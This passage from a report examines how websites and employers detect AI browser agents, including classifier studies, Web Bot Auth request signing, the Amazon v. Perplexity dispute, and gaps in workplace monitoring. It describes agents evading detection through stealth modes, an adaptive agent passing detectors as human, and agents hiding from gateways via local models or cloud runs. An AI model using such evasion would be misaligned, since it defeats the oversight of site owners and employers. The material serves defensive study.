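How much harm a detector does therefore depends less on its precision than on who uses it. An employer whose detector had a precision of 8% would waste its analysts' time and probably switch it off. A government willing to question eleven innocent people to find one dissident could use the same detector, and a recall of 5% would be enough to frighten people out of asking.

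## Recognising undeclared agents at the receiving website

Unlike an observer on the path, a website or its content-delivery network can read every request in full. Some agents declare themselves, and a site can check the claim, but many look like ordinary visitors. To recognise those, the site has to find signs of automation in the requests, the browser and how the visitor uses the page.

### What the site can read

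Each request carries headers, lines of text that give the browser's name and version, its preferred languages and what triggered the request. An ordinary browser fills them in consistently. Kang and colleagues found that 89% of requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent, had combinations of headers that no real browser would produce. Another open-source agent, AutoGen, usually named Microsoft Edge in one header and a windowless version of Chrome in another. Agents can also differ in their settings for HTTP/2, which carries many requests over one connection. Browser Use gave one request a priority of 220, while the other five agents in the study used 256.

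Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores from the browser. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found in *FP-Agent* that ChatGPT Agent, which runs on OpenAI's servers, always reported 13 cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* gives the same two values from separate tests.

The script can also record what the visitor does. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, people moved the mouse along a continuous path, while each agent's pointer jumped straight to where it was about to click. Three of the seven agents pasted text into forms, and three others typed with an average of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, far faster than any person.

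None of this applies to an agent that fetches a page without a browser, as a coding agent may do when it reads release notes. Such a client runs no scripts, so the site can easily tell that it is automated, but not whether a model is controlling it.

### Agents in the user's own browser

An agent that runs in its provider's cloud usually browses from a machine there that looks much the same on every visit. Claude for Chrome is an extension that runs in the user's own browser, so the site sees the user's home IP address, TLS client fingerprint, screen and fonts, and perhaps the cookie of a logged-in account. Blocking that address also blocks the user and everyone else in the house.

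Browser properties help little here because they mostly describe the computer. Wang and colleagues got identical browser fingerprints from Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser when all three ran on a Mac. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, a classifier that used only the IP address and the TLS fingerprint recognised the cloud agents perfectly but confused the local ones with each other. Cloud agents don't always come from recognisable addresses, though. An address-reputation service marked only 1% to 2% of visits by Skyvern and the standard cloud version of Browser Use as coming from data centres.

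That leaves behaviour, which changes if the agent takes over from the person partway through a session, for example to do the shopping after the user logs in. The three main studies recorded people and agents separately, so they can't show how well a site would recognise a mixed session.

### Results on three test sites

Wang and colleagues built a site where visitors could book a flight, shop or post in a forum. Seven agents each made 1,000 visits. Five ran on the researchers' computers (Atlas, Browser Use, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Skyvern) and two in the cloud (ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Manus). For comparison, 56 undergraduates provided 546 recordings. The researchers trained a classifier on four-fifths of the data to identify each visitor as a particular agent or a human, and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score was 0.82 with browser properties alone, 0.999 with behaviour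 alone and 1.000 with both. With both, it reached its best performance after about a minute of activity.

The researchers also turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. These fully blocked only Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. The comparison is uneven because the researchers had trained their classifier on these seven agents, while the free controls mainly target known crawlers. In July 2026, after this test, Cloudflare released Precursor, a paid product that works more like the researchers' method. Cloudflare's *Introducing Precursor* describes a script that collects behavioural signals throughout a visit. These include mouse movement, scrolling and typing rhythm, and clipboard activity, according to Lagonsin's *Cloudflare launches Precursor to spot bots in sessions* (2026).

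Detecting agents early is as important as detecting them accurately. Kang and colleagues sent six agents through seven test pages 30 times each, and compared them with 30 people and three traditional crawlers. With behaviour included, their classifier separated the agents from the people without error over a full visit, but its F1 score was just over 60% after only three requests. TLS and headers were the most useful signals at that stage, but neither could identify Gemini's agent, whose connections looked like those of Claude and ChatGPT. A shop can wait for better evidence until the visitor reaches the checkout, but a news site has to decide sooner because it delivers the article in response to one of the first requests.

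*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reports tests of defences that sites already use. The researchers set up honeypot sites, which exist only to attract and record automated visitors, with nine combinations of protection, including a robots.txt file (a request to crawlers to stay away), CAPTCHAs, a computing puzzle that the browser has to solve, and Cloudflare's free tools. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome with the Sonnet 4.5 model passed all nine. Both ran in ordinary Chrome on the researchers' machines. With the Opus 4.5 model, Claude for Chrome failed one CAPTCHA because it didn't manage the click.

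The researchers recorded 1,383 visits by six agents, several older automation tools and themselves. All six agents were distinguishable, although the classifier confused two modes of Browser Use. Attempts at disguise often made agents easier to detect. In its stealth mode, the cloud version of Browser Use failed two checks that it passed without stealth mode, and 98% of its visits came from addresses marked as data centres. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed the details the browser reported, producing combinations that real browsers rarely have. However, another disguise mode of Crawl4AI passed two checks that the default version failed, and failed only one that the default version passed.

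| Study | Human baseline | F1, connection signals | F1, headers or browser properties | F1, behaviour | F1, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 56 students | – | 0.82 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Kang and colleagues | 30 people | 0.74 (TLS) | 0.79 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* | The researchers themselves | 0.79 (address and TLS) | 0.93 | – | 0.993 |

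### Why the scores would be lower on a real site

The human baselines are narrow. Students in one university's classes type and scroll more alike than the public does. To protect participants' privacy, the 30 people in the study by Kang and colleagues all used the researchers' laptop, so the network signals that marked a visitor as human came from one machine. In the honeypot study, people and local agents used the same two Linux computers, and the classifier may have learned small differences in how the researchers set up each session.

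The test sites also made some agents easier to identify. Four of the six agents that Kang and colleagues tested skipped the last page in all 30 runs, and the classifier's inputs included which pages a visitor had opened. Wang and colleagues checked how much their result depended on the tasks by training on two and testing on the third. The F1 score from behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser properties added, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97, but those properties came from the same few test computers in training and testing. A classifier would not have that advantage with agents running on thousands of different home computers.

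Every classifier in the table chose from a fixed list of visitors it had trained on, but a real site will meet agents that its detector has never seen. In the nearest thing to a replication, *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude drove Chrome through Playwright, a common automation tool. Of four detectors trained only on people and simulated bots, three classified 30% to 39% of the agent sessions as human, and one caught them all. When the researchers added agents as a third category, the detectors they retrained recognised every agent session.

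Choudhary and colleagues' detector recognised Claude by the absence of the small pointer and scroll-wheel events that a physical mouse produces. These events were missing even when the agent followed recorded human mouse paths. The researchers had also expected agents to pause while the model worked and then act in a burst, but the detector performed just as well without the features designed to measure this. They expect the missing events to stop being a useful sign for agents that don't control the browser through tools like the one tested. The test used one model and one tool. The human recordings came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, so some of the difference between Claude and people may come from the recording method.

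*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) covers the narrower problem of identifying which of 14 models is driving an agent. A classifier that saw only the agent's actions on the page reached an F1 score of up to 96%, but it did little better than guessing when the same models ran in different agent software. It was also poor at noticing a model that it had not trained on. A detector therefore needs new training data whenever a popular agent changes its software. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions, and Wang and colleagues kept the two open-source agents at fixed versions.

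None of the agents in the three main studies adapted to the detector. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) built one that did. Publicly released detectors accepted its behaviour as human, although the timing between its actions remained a possible clue. Most agent makers have had little reason to do this, since their products already get past common defences. If many sites began to block agents by their behaviour, some makers would probably make their agents imitate people more closely.

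Keeping up with these changes requires data from more traffic than most websites receive. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) argues that reliable passive detection needs large and varied data, which favours companies that see a broad share of the web. A small shop will therefore probably have to buy detection from its content-delivery network or another vendor, and will find it hard to check how often the product is wrong.

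### How many visitors are agents

Published figures for "AI traffic" range from less than 1% to more than 10%, mainly because some count crawlers and others count agents that act for a person. Most of the companies that publish these figures sell detection. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of agents. Its data come from the detection service that Packer sells to a few dozen customers, and a low figure does not help him sell it. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from DataDome, a bot-protection company. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) covers data from 51Degrees, which sells device detection.

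| Who measured it | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Packer's service | 9.8 million visitors in the 30 days to 28 November 2026 | 0.2% agents, 44% bots |
| Microsoft Clarity, a web analytics service, cited by Packer | Agent sessions, in data ending on 9 September | 5.2 million across 230,511 projects, or about 23 each |
| DataDome, reported by Pogorelec | Requests from agents that use a browser, in September | 58.2 million, up from 12.5 million in August |
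| 51Degrees, reported by Benjamin | AI bots of all kinds, reported in September | 13% of web traffic |
| Cloudflare, reported by Lagonsin | Bots of all kinds, reported in July | About 57% of web traffic |

DataDome also reported nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests for the third quarter, but two Meta crawlers sent almost half of them. Agents that use a browser sent well under 1% of the total in an average month, though their share is growing quickly. Clarity recorded an 88% rise in agent sessions over three weeks.

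Much of the current agent traffic comes from Meta's Muse, which none of the three studies tested. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, reports that Muse sent 59% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security, another detection vendor, saw in October, while Comet sent 3.6%. Muse became fully available on 22 September and runs in Meta's cloud. DataDome found that 99.3% of a sample of Muse requests came from cloud and content-delivery addresses, so a site can separate most of them from home users by address alone. On these figures, agents in users' own browsers are a small part of the problem, but vendors can count only the agents they recognise, and browser agents are the easiest to miss.

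Packer estimates that agents make up about 0.35% of visitors when bots are excluded, so a detector needs a very low false-positive rate. The combined classifier of Wang and colleagues made no mistakes, but it was tested on only about 109 human recordings, a fifth of the 546. With so few, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.7%, in which case only about one flag in nine would be right. Showing that nine flags in ten are right at this base rate would require a perfect record on about 7,700 human sessions, which should come from many kinds of people. Such a record is hard to collect on a live site, because the site usually can't find out whether an undeclared visitor was a person.

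### Acting on a flag

A detector that relies on mouse and typing data can mistake people for agents. A tap on a phone leaves no mouse track, a password manager fills in a form at once, and someone who can't use a mouse may move through the page with the keyboard. A site that blocks every visitor without mouse movement would shut out phone users and people who rely on the keyboard. Testing a detector on students with laptops is a poor way to measure how often it makes these mistakes.

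A milder response does less harm when the flag is wrong. A shop could let a flagged visitor browse, then ask the account holder to confirm before payment. A quarter of the agent sessions in Clarity's data reached a checkout, so that would be a useful point for the check. A site that recognises agents can also show them different content, and Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that it could mislead one particular model while showing everyone else a normal page.

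Behavioural detection also affects visitors whom the site never flags. To find one agent among 300 people, the site has to record how all of them move, scroll and type. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research that identified individual users among 100,000 from their browsing behaviour and browser properties, with an F1 score of 0.869. A site that collects this data to keep agents out could therefore use it to recognise returning visitors who have deleted their cookies.

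## Checking the identity an agent declares

A website needs behavioural detection only for agents that do not identify themselves. Many operators declare their agents because a site may let in a visitor it recognises as useful. But some declarations are very easy to copy, so the site has to know how hard a declaration is to fake and how much it can learn from a genuine one.

### Requests, names and addresses

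The oldest method, robots.txt, does not check a crawler's identity. A site publishes a file that names crawlers and lists the pages each one should avoid, and cooperative crawlers read it first and skip those pages. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed the convention in 1994. In the formal standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022) warn that the rules do not control access. If a crawler ignores the file, the server still delivers the page.

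Koster designed robots.txt for crawlers, and people disagree about whether it applies to an agent that opens one page because its user asked for it. Perplexity, an AI search company, has said in its documentation that its software for such requests can generally ignore the file. The user may see little difference from opening the page in a browser, but the publisher loses a reader who would have seen the advertisements.

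The simplest clue to a visitor's identity is the user-agent string, a header that names the client. The client writes this header itself, so it can use any name. In a 2026 count, the content-delivery company Fastly found more than six million requests falsely labeled as coming from AI crawlers. A site that admitted AI crawlers by name would have let in all of these requests, and a site that complained to the named companies would have blamed the wrong ones. Even counting the fake requests takes other evidence, because the name in a fake request looks the same as in a real one.

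The header can also be awkward for honest operators. An agent driving the Chromium browser may have to identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even if its operator wants sites to distinguish it from ordinary users (Meunier and Major, 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*).

IP addresses are harder to fake, because the site sends its reply to the address the request came from. Some AI companies publish the ranges their crawlers use, and sites compare each visitor's address with the list. But many agents run on rented cloud servers. The cloud platform and the agent's operator both publish the same address as their own, and little evidence ties it to the operator. Buying a dedicated range is expensive, and the range may have a bad reputation from its previous owner. An operator could instead agree on a password with each site, but Meunier and Major consider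 this impractical beyond a few partnerships.

### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth lets an automated client prove that it is linked to a web address without arranging anything beforehand with the site it visits. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a finished standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. The client's operator needs a private key that creates signatures and a matching public key that checks them.

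Suppose a company at agent.example runs a coding agent, and the agent wants to read release notes at docs.example.

1. The company creates the key pair and keeps the private key secret.
2. It publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed path on agent.example that anyone can fetch over an encrypted connection.
3. When the agent requests the release notes, its software lists the parts of the request it wants to protect, signs them with the private key and adds three headers to the request.
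4. The documentation site finds the address of the key directory in the Signature-Agent header and fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The site picks out the right public key, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature. It also checks that the signature has not expired.

The signed request contains the following information.

| Part of the request | Value in this example | Purpose |
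|---|---|---|
| Request line and host | GET /releases/2.0 at docs.example | Asks for the page |
| Signature-Agent header | agent.example | Gives the location of the key directory |
| Signature-Input header, components | Site name, method, path and Signature-Agent entry | Lists what the signature covers |
| Signature-Input header, created | 1796472000 | Time of signing in seconds since 1970: noon UTC on 5 December 2026 |
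| Signature-Input header, expires | 1796472300 | Five minutes later |
| Signature-Input header, keyid | A hash of the public key | Selects the key from the directory |
| Signature-Input header, tag | web-bot-auth | Distinguishes this use from other HTTP signatures |
| Signature header | A long string of characters | The signature itself |

The example covers more than the draft requires. An agent may sign only the site's name and the Signature-Agent entry, but then anyone who obtains a copy of the request can reuse its signature for any page on that site until it expires. Signing the method and path as well limits the signature to one kind of request for one page. The signature covers the request body, such as the contents of an order form, only if the agent also signs a digest of it. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of at most 24 hours. The minimum signature seems adequate for release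 notes, but a shop should ask for a broader signature and a much shorter expiry before it accepts an order.

The check may show that the signature is valid or invalid, or the site may lack the information to decide, for example because the key directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an undecided result as one signal among others. If sites counted it as a failure, an outage at one operator would make all its agents look like impostors.

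The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key quickly. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but a site continues to accept it until the site's saved copy expires. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day, so a thief could keep using the key for that long. Sites also have to store each key together with the address where they found it. Otherwise, a site could credit a request to a company whose directory it had never fetched.

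### Who signs and who checks

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on Web Bot Auth. The group's draft of 1 September 2026 replaced an earlier one by the same two people, who work for Cloudflare and Google. The group intends the draft to become a standard, but it is still a working document that can change at any time and expires on 5 March 2027. The format has already changed once, and some agents still send an older form of the Signature-Agent header.

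OpenAI has signed ChatGPT Agent's requests since 2025. Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers for agents, also provides a signed identity. It compares this identity to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many parties accept it.

Cloudflare checks signatures on behalf of the sites behind its network, so a small site does not have to run the check itself. It already had a programme of verified bots, whose operators it vets. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that agents complicate this vetting because a bot's owner is no longer the only person directing it. Cloudflare therefore has a separate category for signed agents.

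Payment companies have a strong reason to adopt signatures, because a merchant who accepts an order from an unknown agent may later have to refund it. Cloudflare (2025) announced in October that Mastercard would build Web Bot Auth into its Agent Pay service and that American Express would use it in its programme. Visa was adding related protocols to its payment platform. According to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, merchants can use these protocols to recognise an agent both while it browses and when it pays.

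Even so, Meunier and Major note that most web requests carry no signature.

### What a valid signature proves

Verifying the request shows the documentation site that someone with a key from agent.example signed the listed parts, but not who runs agent.example or whether that person is honest. Cloudflare's *Building a better Internet with responsible AI bot principles* proposes that AI companies publicly name the legal entity responsible for each bot and provide a contact, but this principle is voluntary and separate from the signature.

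An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because the protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised". With signatures, an allowlist is therefore much more reliable than a blocklist. A shop can admit three agent services it trusts, and nobody else can pass as one of them without stealing a key. If the shop blocks a fourth, that service can come back under a new name or without a signature.

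The signature doesn't reveal the agent's purpose either. The same key can sign a request to compare prices for one customer and a request to copy the whole catalogue. An agent may add a header that states its intention and sign that too, but the signature proves only who made the statement. It also doesn't prove a person's consent, because the protocol does not authenticate users, so an agent with a valid signature could be shopping with a stolen password.

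A missing signature doesn't show whether a visitor is a person or an agent, because people's browsers normally don't sign their requests and neither do many agents. Treating every unsigned visitor as a person would admit all undeclared agents, while blocking unsigned visitors would turn away nearly all customers. Signatures let a site identify some visitors, but it still needs methods for recognising undeclared agents among the rest.

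Signing is hardest for agents that run on users' computers. If the maker puts one private key in every copy of its software, somebody will probably extract it and use it elsewhere. If each user gets a separate key, websites can track that user across the web, which is why Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individuals. The maker could sign every request on its own servers, but it would then learn at least which sites each user visits.

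### The person behind the agent

A shop that verifies a signature knows which company's agent has arrived, but not who the customer is. Bryan Becker discusses this problem in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, published on Cloudflare's blog on 5 November 2026. Rijo (2026) describes it in detail in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*.

Becker mainly discusses agents that control a browser or computer in the cloud on a user's instructions, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. The agent's operator stands between the user and the site, so the site loses direct information about the user. VPNs and cloud browsers already had this effect, but a site could block them and ask the user to turn them off. Becker argues that sites will lose this option once most traffic comes from agents. The post gives no date for that and no figure for current agent traffic.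 If agents make up about 0.2% of visitors, as Packer estimates, most sites can block them for now without losing much traffic.

Most of the 14 problems in Cloudflare's post cost the website money. The site may have to handle a disputed purchase or an abused password, or serve an article to an agent without anyone seeing the advertisements. Cloudflare sells its services to websites, which may explain the emphasis, but the examples are plausible. Fraud checks and loyalty schemes are designed for customers who visit the site themselves.

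Becker proposes an "Intermediation Principle", under which an agent acting between a user and a site changes neither their business relationship nor anyone's security duties. The site should be able to recognise and serve the user, and hold the user accountable, as it would on a direct visit. It should also be able to hold the agent and its operator accountable, because an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once.

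To apply different rules to an agent and its user, a site must know both identities behind a request. *Who's Asking*, by the payments company Block, reaches the same conclusion about software inside a company. If a service acts under its own name and hides the user, it tends to receive broad permanent access. If it acts under the user's name, auditors have more trouble separating its actions from the user's, and other systems can't easily apply different rules to the two.

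Web Bot Auth covers only part of this. Meunier and Major give an example in which Alice's agent uses a remote browser, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The browser's signature also covers the agent's, so the site can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. It cannot verify that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, or that Alice authorised the agent. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate specification.

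Cloudflare offers a partial remedy called a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. Suppose 5,000 people use the same agent at a shop and one of them pays with stolen cards. The shop can use the ID to block that account, rather than having to block all 5,000 or put up with the fraud. But the shop still doesn't know who that person is, or whether an honest customer approved a particular order. The remedy also seems to depend on the agent's operator to stop banned users from returning under new IDs.

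For the longer term, Cloudflare has set out a four-level scale of user identity and announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to bring proposals to standards bodies. It has not named the coalition's members.

### Whether a user's agent must identify itself

These methods depend on operators wanting sites to recognise their agents. Perplexity chose not to identify its shopping assistant to sites, and Amazon sued the company in November 2025.

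Comet, Perplexity's browser, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI assistant. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), Amazon had refused permission both before and after Comet's release. The dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string showing that an AI agent was active, which Amazon could have used to block the assistant. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon had blocked the assistant once.

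According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past its barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising and upselling. Amazon's complaint is reasonable, because it can't apply its rules to a visitor it doesn't recognise, and its staff spent many hours building tools to detect Comet. But Perplexity has little reason to declare an agent if declaring it only gets it blocked, particularly by a company that launched its own AI agents in 2025.

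On 9 March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, which would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case and vacated it on 4 August.

Smith reasoned that the law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and that the user is the person who accesses Amazon's computers. The assistant is a tool, and Perplexity's servers never connect directly to Amazon's. The court took its clearest description of this traffic from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined in support of Perplexity. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users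 to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that interpretation.

On 10 September the court rejected another request from Amazon and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon has amended its complaint and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts. The ruling depends on how the traffic flows, so new evidence about the servers could change the outcome.

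Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". That goes further than the opinion, which concerns only the meaning of "access" on the facts before the court. Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, such as tort law, and whether different evidence might show that it exercises enough control over the assistant. The reasoning also fits cloud agents less well. Muse runs on Meta's machines, which connect to the shop themselves, so a court might conclude that Meta accesses the site. Constantin reports that Amazon has blocked Muse as well.

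The court did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. Smith notes that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service, but Amazon can only enforce them if it recognises the assistant. The terms also bind Amazon's customers, so the obvious penalty would be to suspend their accounts. Unless a law requires disclosure, a site that wants to know about an agent on a user's own computer has to detect it or give its maker a reason to declare it.

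### Identifiers for individual agents

Alan Chan and co-authors proposed more detailed identification before Web Bot Auth existed. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers agent identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, with information attached for anyone who deals with it. A user could check whether the system has a safety certificate, an investigator could find whom to question after an incident, and someone facing a malfunctioning system could find whom to ask to shut it down. The paper compares these IDs to aircraft IDs, which identify one plane and also lead to information about others of the same model. It considers IDs most justified for systems that can have a large effect, for instance by moving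 money or contacting people.

An instance ID would help an investigator trace the user more precisely than the operator's signature alone. If a cloud agent places 500 fraudulent orders, the signature identifies only the company that runs the agent. The instance ID identifies the specific run, which the company can match to a user in its logs. The public part of the ID need not name anyone. However, an ID that is only a line of text is as easy to copy as a user-agent string, so a site would want the operator to sign it.

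*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "log in with" buttons, to record a user's consent to an agent acting for them. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records that this user authorised this agent and within what limits. A shop could then refuse an order above the customer's spending limit. This would supply much of what Becker finds missing, but only if the agent's operator takes part and the shop trusts the service that vouches for the user. Even within the limits, the shop could not be sure that the user consented to a particular order, because an agent that follows hidden instructions on a web page still holds a valid token.

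### Gatekeepers and anonymity

Whoever decides which signatures to accept has power over who can use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* calls the protocol a good building block but objects to how Cloudflare applies it. To become a verified bot or signed agent, a developer has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic. A home-made agent that visits ten sites a week may never qualify, even if it behaves well. Cloudflare also removes agents that become inactive and lists them again when their traffic returns.

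Defenders of the protocol can reply that it needs no central list, because anyone with a domain name can publish a key, and any site can check it and decide whether to trust its owner. Meunier and Major also write that the draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. Cloudflare's directory, BotBase, has also become less exclusive. According to Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, BotBase aims to include all known bots and agents, good or bad, and a bot that abuses trust loses its verified status.

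These replies are more convincing about the protocol itself than about the way people will probably use it. Few small sites will assess agents themselves, and many will keep their security provider's defaults. If a few large networks challenge every agent they have not approved, the open protocol won't help developers whose agents are missing from their lists. The networks could reduce this problem by publishing their criteria and judging small agents by conduct instead of traffic volume.

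The other objection concerns privacy. People can read most of the public web without giving their names, and if sites routinely ask agents for identification, they could start asking the agents' users too. In April, Cloudflare (2026) argued that telling bots from humans does not solve a site's problems, because "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". A site often needs to know whether a visitor will overload it or has abused it before.

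With anonymous credentials, an issuer gives a credential to the user's software, which can later prove to a website that the credential is valid without revealing which one it is. Cloudflare describes how a site could use such credentials to limit each user's requests or block one malicious user without identifying anyone or tracking them between requests. The IETF's work on a standard is still at an early stage.

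This answers the privacy objection better than the gatekeeper objection. Each site still has to decide which credential issuers to trust. If sites mostly trust large technology companies, a person without an account at any of them may face more checks than an agent that has one.

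## Finding the agents that the network does not see

Signed requests identify agents whose makers want websites to recognise them, but an employer looking for unapproved agents must find software that nobody has declared. Some of that software never sends its traffic past a point the employer controls. A gateway log that shows little or no agent traffic may therefore mean that staff follow the policy, or that their agents' traffic doesn't pass through the gateway.

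### Where the traffic goes missing

Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run a downloaded model on the laptop and answer an agent's requests on a local port, so the traffic between the agent and the model never leaves the computer. The gateway may record the download of the model, which is many gigabytes, and it still carries the agent's connections to websites, but those look like the developer's own. This gap matters a great deal for a rule about approved agents, because an agent with a local model can delete files or follow planted instructions like any other. A rule about confidential data is little affected, since the prompts stay on the laptop.

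When an employee works from home, their laptop connects through their own internet provider, so the company's network log doesn't include its traffic unless the laptop runs a proxy client. An agent that appears in the log only on the two days its user comes to the office may also be running on the three days they work from home.

Some agents run in another company's cloud. GitHub's cloud coding agent, for example, edits files and runs tests on machines that GitHub provides. The employee starts it from a website that the employer probably already allows, and the model calls, commands and downloads pass between servers outside the employer's network. The agent doesn't run on the employee's laptop, so searching the laptop won't find it either. The employer has to rely on the service's account settings and activity logs, which it can read for company accounts but not for personal ones.

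Scripts that run for only a few seconds are hard to identify as agents. A gateway records their connections, but one short exchange with a model provider looks like a single question from a chat program. An hourly check of the laptop will usually miss them, and Canale and Soulis note that the traces Windows keeps of a Python script show only that Python ran.

The table compares a gateway in the office with an hourly scan of the device.

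| Agent | Gateway in the office | Hourly scan of the device |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a listed provider from an office laptop | Records the connection | Finds it if it is active and the scan can identify the provider |
| Uses a model on the laptop | Records only its visits to websites | Finds common model software |
| Runs on a laptop at home without a proxy client | Records nothing | Works as in the office |
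| Runs in a provider's cloud | Records only the user's visit to the service | Finds nothing |
| Calls a listed provider for a few seconds | Records one short connection | Usually finds nothing |
| Runs in a virtual machine on the laptop | Records the connection | Finds nothing inside the virtual machine |
| Uses an unlisted relay | Records an unknown address | Finds it only if the laptop's settings reveal the relay |

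The two methods fail in different cases, which is the main reason to use both. Both miss cloud agents and unlisted relays.

### What a model on a laptop can do

The size of the local-model gap depends on how good the models are that fit on an employee's machine. A rough rule gives the memory a model needs:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers usually compress local models to about 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs at least 13.5 GB of memory. *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) gives about 18 GB for Qwen3.8-27B, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Microsoft's software runs this model on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and the developer can connect it to GitHub Copilot and keep working offline. On that card the model can handle up to 64,000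 tokens at once. An agent's conversation grows with every call, so a large project may exceed that limit. Handling the full 262,000 tokens takes a card with 32 GB or more.

Qwen3.8-27B, a local model, scores 73% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), reported scores for the largest open and closed models range from 88% to 91%. The developers ran their models in different agent software, so the comparison is approximate, but the local model fails about a quarter of the tasks and the large ones about a tenth.

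Alibaba released a better small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local use and coding. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, which makes it faster on modest hardware. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that it runs in 18 GB of memory. It scores 25 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, compared with 20 for Qwen3.8-27B and 28 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

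People who use such models for work are more cautious about them than the scores suggest. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes a small software business whose graphics card paid for itself within two or three months. Ellis still does not trust the local model unsupervised, because it can loop endlessly or invent facts, most often when compressed to fit a consumer card. Boykis (2026), in *Running local models is good now*, estimates from personal experience, not measurement, that local coding agents running on a 2022 Mac with 64 GB of memory have about 75% of the accuracy and speed of the leading models. Both wrote in June, before the newest model appeared.

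The strongest open models are closer to the frontier, but no laptop can hold them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. James (2026) reported for Tom's Hardware that its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would take up 1,400 GB, or about 58 graphics cards of 24 GB. Between these extremes are models that fit a powerful desktop. In a test of open coding models on one Nvidia server chip, a 108 GB model ran at 30 tokens a second and a 480 GB model at 17 (*React-ing to Grace Hopper 200*, 2026). The same paper priced a pair of Apple desktops that could barely hold the larger model at 22,000 Australian dollars. A team that shares such a machine would send its prompts across the office network but not through the company's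 internet gateway.

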